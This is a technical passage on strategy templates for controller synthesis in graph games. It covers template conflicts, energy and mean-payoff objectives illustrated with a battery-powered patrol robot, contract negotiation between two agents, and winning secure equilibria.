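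To test how well templates combine, they chose four converted games with at least 20 states and a non-empty winning region. They added one to three random objectives, whose sets contained between 10% and 90% of the states, and drew 100 samples for each setting. When they added one Büchi objective to another, at most 36% of the combinations had a conflict. Conflicts were more frequent with co-Büchi objectives and with sets of 60% to 80% of the states. The tests do not show whether a conflict arose because the objectives contradict each other or because the templates exclude a solution that exists, and four games is a small sample.

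They also tested whether a robot can use the freedom in a template to save time. In the grid example, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $m$. A failed attempt costs one move and a second move before the next attempt. The expected number of moves is therefore

$$\frac{2}{m}-1 .$$

The coin-tossing strategy needs three moves on average, which agrees with the paper's simulations. The controlled robot can get close to 1.2 moves if it knows that the other robot moves clockwise 90% of the time. The adaptive strategy starts with equal probabilities and shifts them towards the direction that has worked better. In 10,000 simulated runs per setting, it was noticeably faster than the fixed strategy against some opponents.

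The tests assume that the other robot's probabilities never change. If the controlled robot prefers one direction with probability 0.9 and the other robot reacts to this, $m$ drops to 0.1 and the expected time rises to 19 moves. The template still guarantees success with probability 1, but it does not bound the expected time.

### Batteries and average costs

*Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends templates to energy and mean-payoff objectives, which are defined by weights on the edges. A weight can represent, for example, the charge that a robot gains or loses on an edge. An energy objective requires that the starting credit plus the sum of all weights so far never fall below zero. A mean-payoff objective requires that the average weight per step stay at or above a given value in the long run.

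Suppose the patrol robot gains one unit of charge for each step it waits at the dock, and each round costs two:

$$w(p\to p)=1,\qquad w(p\to q)=-2,\qquad w(q\to p)=0 .$$

The three original conditions cannot describe how to keep the battery from running out. If $p\to q$ is not unsafe, any template with a follower that uses $p\to q$ also lets the robot begin with any finite number of rounds in a row, and enough rounds will empty the battery. A template can therefore keep the robot safe only by forbidding rounds completely.

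A rule that takes the charge into account is much less restrictive. The following thresholds illustrate such a rule, though not in the paper's notation. Let $c(v)$ be the smallest charge with which the robot can continue from $v$ forever. At a system vertex,

$$c(v)=\min_{v\to u}\ \max\bigl(0,\ c(u)-w(v\to u)\bigr),$$

and at an environment vertex the minimum becomes a maximum, because the environment player may choose the most expensive edge. The required values are the smallest solution of these equations. The robot may take an edge $v\to u$ whenever its charge is at least $\max(0,\,c(u)-w(v\to u))$. In the patrol game, waiting is always allowed and a round requires two units.

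This rule keeps every winning strategy. An energy objective is a safety objective on pairs of a vertex and a charge, because any violation happens at a definite step. So the argument that safety games have a greatest winning multi-strategy also applies to these pairs.

Mean-payoff objectives behave like liveness objectives. Suppose the robot's average gain must be at least zero. It can make any finite number of rounds without waiting and compensate later, but if it never waits, its average is $-1$, so there is again no greatest winning multi-strategy. If we give the robot an imaginary starting credit, the energy rule guarantees the average, because the robot's total loss can never exceed that credit. But a fixed credit also excludes strategies whose total loss after $n$ steps grows like $\sqrt n$, although their average still tends to zero.

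Anand and colleagues also combine quantitative templates with the original ones. If the patrol robot has to keep making rounds, it must follow the live group $\{p\to q\}$ and respect the threshold of two units. It can do both by waiting two steps before each round. If the charger at the dock fails, waiting adds no charge, and a robot with ten units left can make only five more rounds. Each template can still be followed on its own, and no edge is unsafe or co-live, but the robot can no longer follow both templates together. A conflict test therefore has to check whether the charge can keep returning to the level needed to take the live edge.

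Anand and colleagues apply a prototype to examples from control engineering and show that quantitative templates also help a controller adapt at runtime and take on new objectives one at a time.

### Two agents with different objectives

So far, the system player has had to win whatever the environment does. Two components that one company designs are not adversaries, even if they have different objectives. A central program could compute a strategy for each, but Anand and colleagues point out that these strategies depend heavily on each other. An engineer who changes one may have to change the other.

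In the contract method of Anand and colleagues, each agent computes a template for itself and an assumption about the other agent, which the other takes on as an obligation. If this causes a conflict, the agents add the demands to their objectives and compute again. Anand and colleagues state that the negotiation always terminates and that it finds a contract both agents can carry out whenever the problem has a solution.

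In this version of the delivery game, the direct lane is its own vertex $\ell$, and the warehouse has closed the route from the crossing to the desk. The robot owns the edges $a\to\ell$, $a\to b$, $c\to a$ and $c\to f$. The traffic controller owns $b\to c$, $b\to g$, $\ell\to g$, $g\to a$ and $f\to f$. The robot wants to deliver infinitely often. The traffic controller wants the lane free for repairs from some point on, so it wants the robot to visit $\ell$ only finitely often.

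| | Robot's own template | Robot's assumption about traffic | Traffic's assumption about the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | live group $\{a\to\ell\}$; $c\to f$ unsafe | none | $a\to\ell$ co-live |
| Round 2 | $a\to\ell$ co-live; $c\to f$ unsafe | live group $\{b\to g\}$ | $a\to\ell$ co-live |

In the first round, the robot can win on its own by using the lane, so it requires nothing of the traffic controller. The controller cannot keep the robot out of the lane, so it requires the robot to eventually stop using it. This creates a conflict at the bay, where the only edge in the live group is now co-live.

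In the second round, the robot tries to deliver infinitely often while using the lane only finitely often. It can no longer do this alone, because the traffic controller could always send it from the corridor to the crossing, so it asks for the live group $\{b\to g\}$. Letting the robot out at the desk does not affect the lane, so the traffic controller can accept, and the negotiation ends.

The robot can still use the lane for its first hundred deliveries, and the traffic controller can send the robot to the crossing any finite number of times before letting it out at the desk. Neither has to tell the other about these choices. Once the robot stops using the lane, it returns to the corridor infinitely often, so the live group ensures that it reaches the desk infinitely often.

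### Which cooperative solutions survive

With two agents, a contract can keep every play that satisfies both objectives. Let $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ be the objectives, $\Psi_1$ what the first agent assumes about the second, and $\Psi_2$ what the second assumes about the first. Give the agents the local tasks

$$\Psi_2\wedge(\Psi_1\Rightarrow\Phi_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Psi_1\wedge(\Psi_2\Rightarrow\Phi_2).$$

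If both agents carry out their tasks, both assumptions hold, and so both objectives hold. Conversely, if the assumptions are permissive enough to hold in every play that satisfies both objectives, then every such play also satisfies both tasks, and the contract excludes none of them. The negotiated assumptions in the lane example have this property, since $b\to g$ is the only way to the desk once the robot has stopped using the lane. For parity objectives, such permissive assumptions may require conditional live groups.

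With three agents, an assumption can involve edges of two agents, and dividing it between them may exclude solutions. Suppose a station robot at $t$ needs parts infinitely often. The first courier, at $x$, can deliver a part to $t$ or pass it to the second courier, at $y$, who can deliver it or hand it back. After each delivery, play returns to $x$. The station robot needs the live group $\{x\to t,\ y\to t\}$, which allows every play with infinitely many deliveries.

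The couriers cannot split this group into separate conditions on their own edges without losing solutions. The conditions must exclude the play in which the first courier always passes the part on and the second always hands it back. Restricting the first courier to do this also excludes the solution in which that courier always passes the part on and the second always delivers it. Restricting the second courier excludes the solution in which the second always hands the part back and the first alternates between passing it on and delivering it. A rule such as "if parts keep coming through your hands, deliveries must keep happening" would keep both solutions, but a courier following it has to watch what the other one does. Conditions on a courier's own edges don't require this.

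### When an agent may break the agreement

A contract relies on both agents keeping to it, but game theorists also study agents that might gain by breaking an agreement. In a secure equilibrium, each agent wants above all to satisfy its own objective and, as long as it does, prefers the others to fail. Given these preferences, no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. A secure equilibrium is winning if all the objectives hold. Nayak and Schmuck (2024), in *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games*, look for a most general equilibrium of this kind. Their work is one use of templates for distributed design.

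The lane contract is not a secure equilibrium. The robot can keep using the lane forever, which satisfies its own objective and makes the traffic controller fail. The traffic controller cannot respond, because the lane leads only to the desk and the desk leads only to the bay. No winning secure equilibrium exists from the bay, although the negotiation finds a contract.

Suppose an extra edge $\ell\to\ell$ lets the traffic controller hold the robot in the lane. The agents can then agree on an exact schedule in which the robot always takes the corridor and the traffic controller lets it out alternately at the desk and at the crossing. If the robot enters the lane, the traffic controller holds it there forever. If the traffic controller departs from the schedule at the corridor, the robot takes the lane on every later visit to the bay. Each threat makes the agent that breaks the schedule fail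 its own objective, so neither gains by breaking it. The schedule is therefore part of a winning secure equilibrium. But it is stricter than the contract, which lets the robot use the lane any finite number of times, so that no single trip breaches it.
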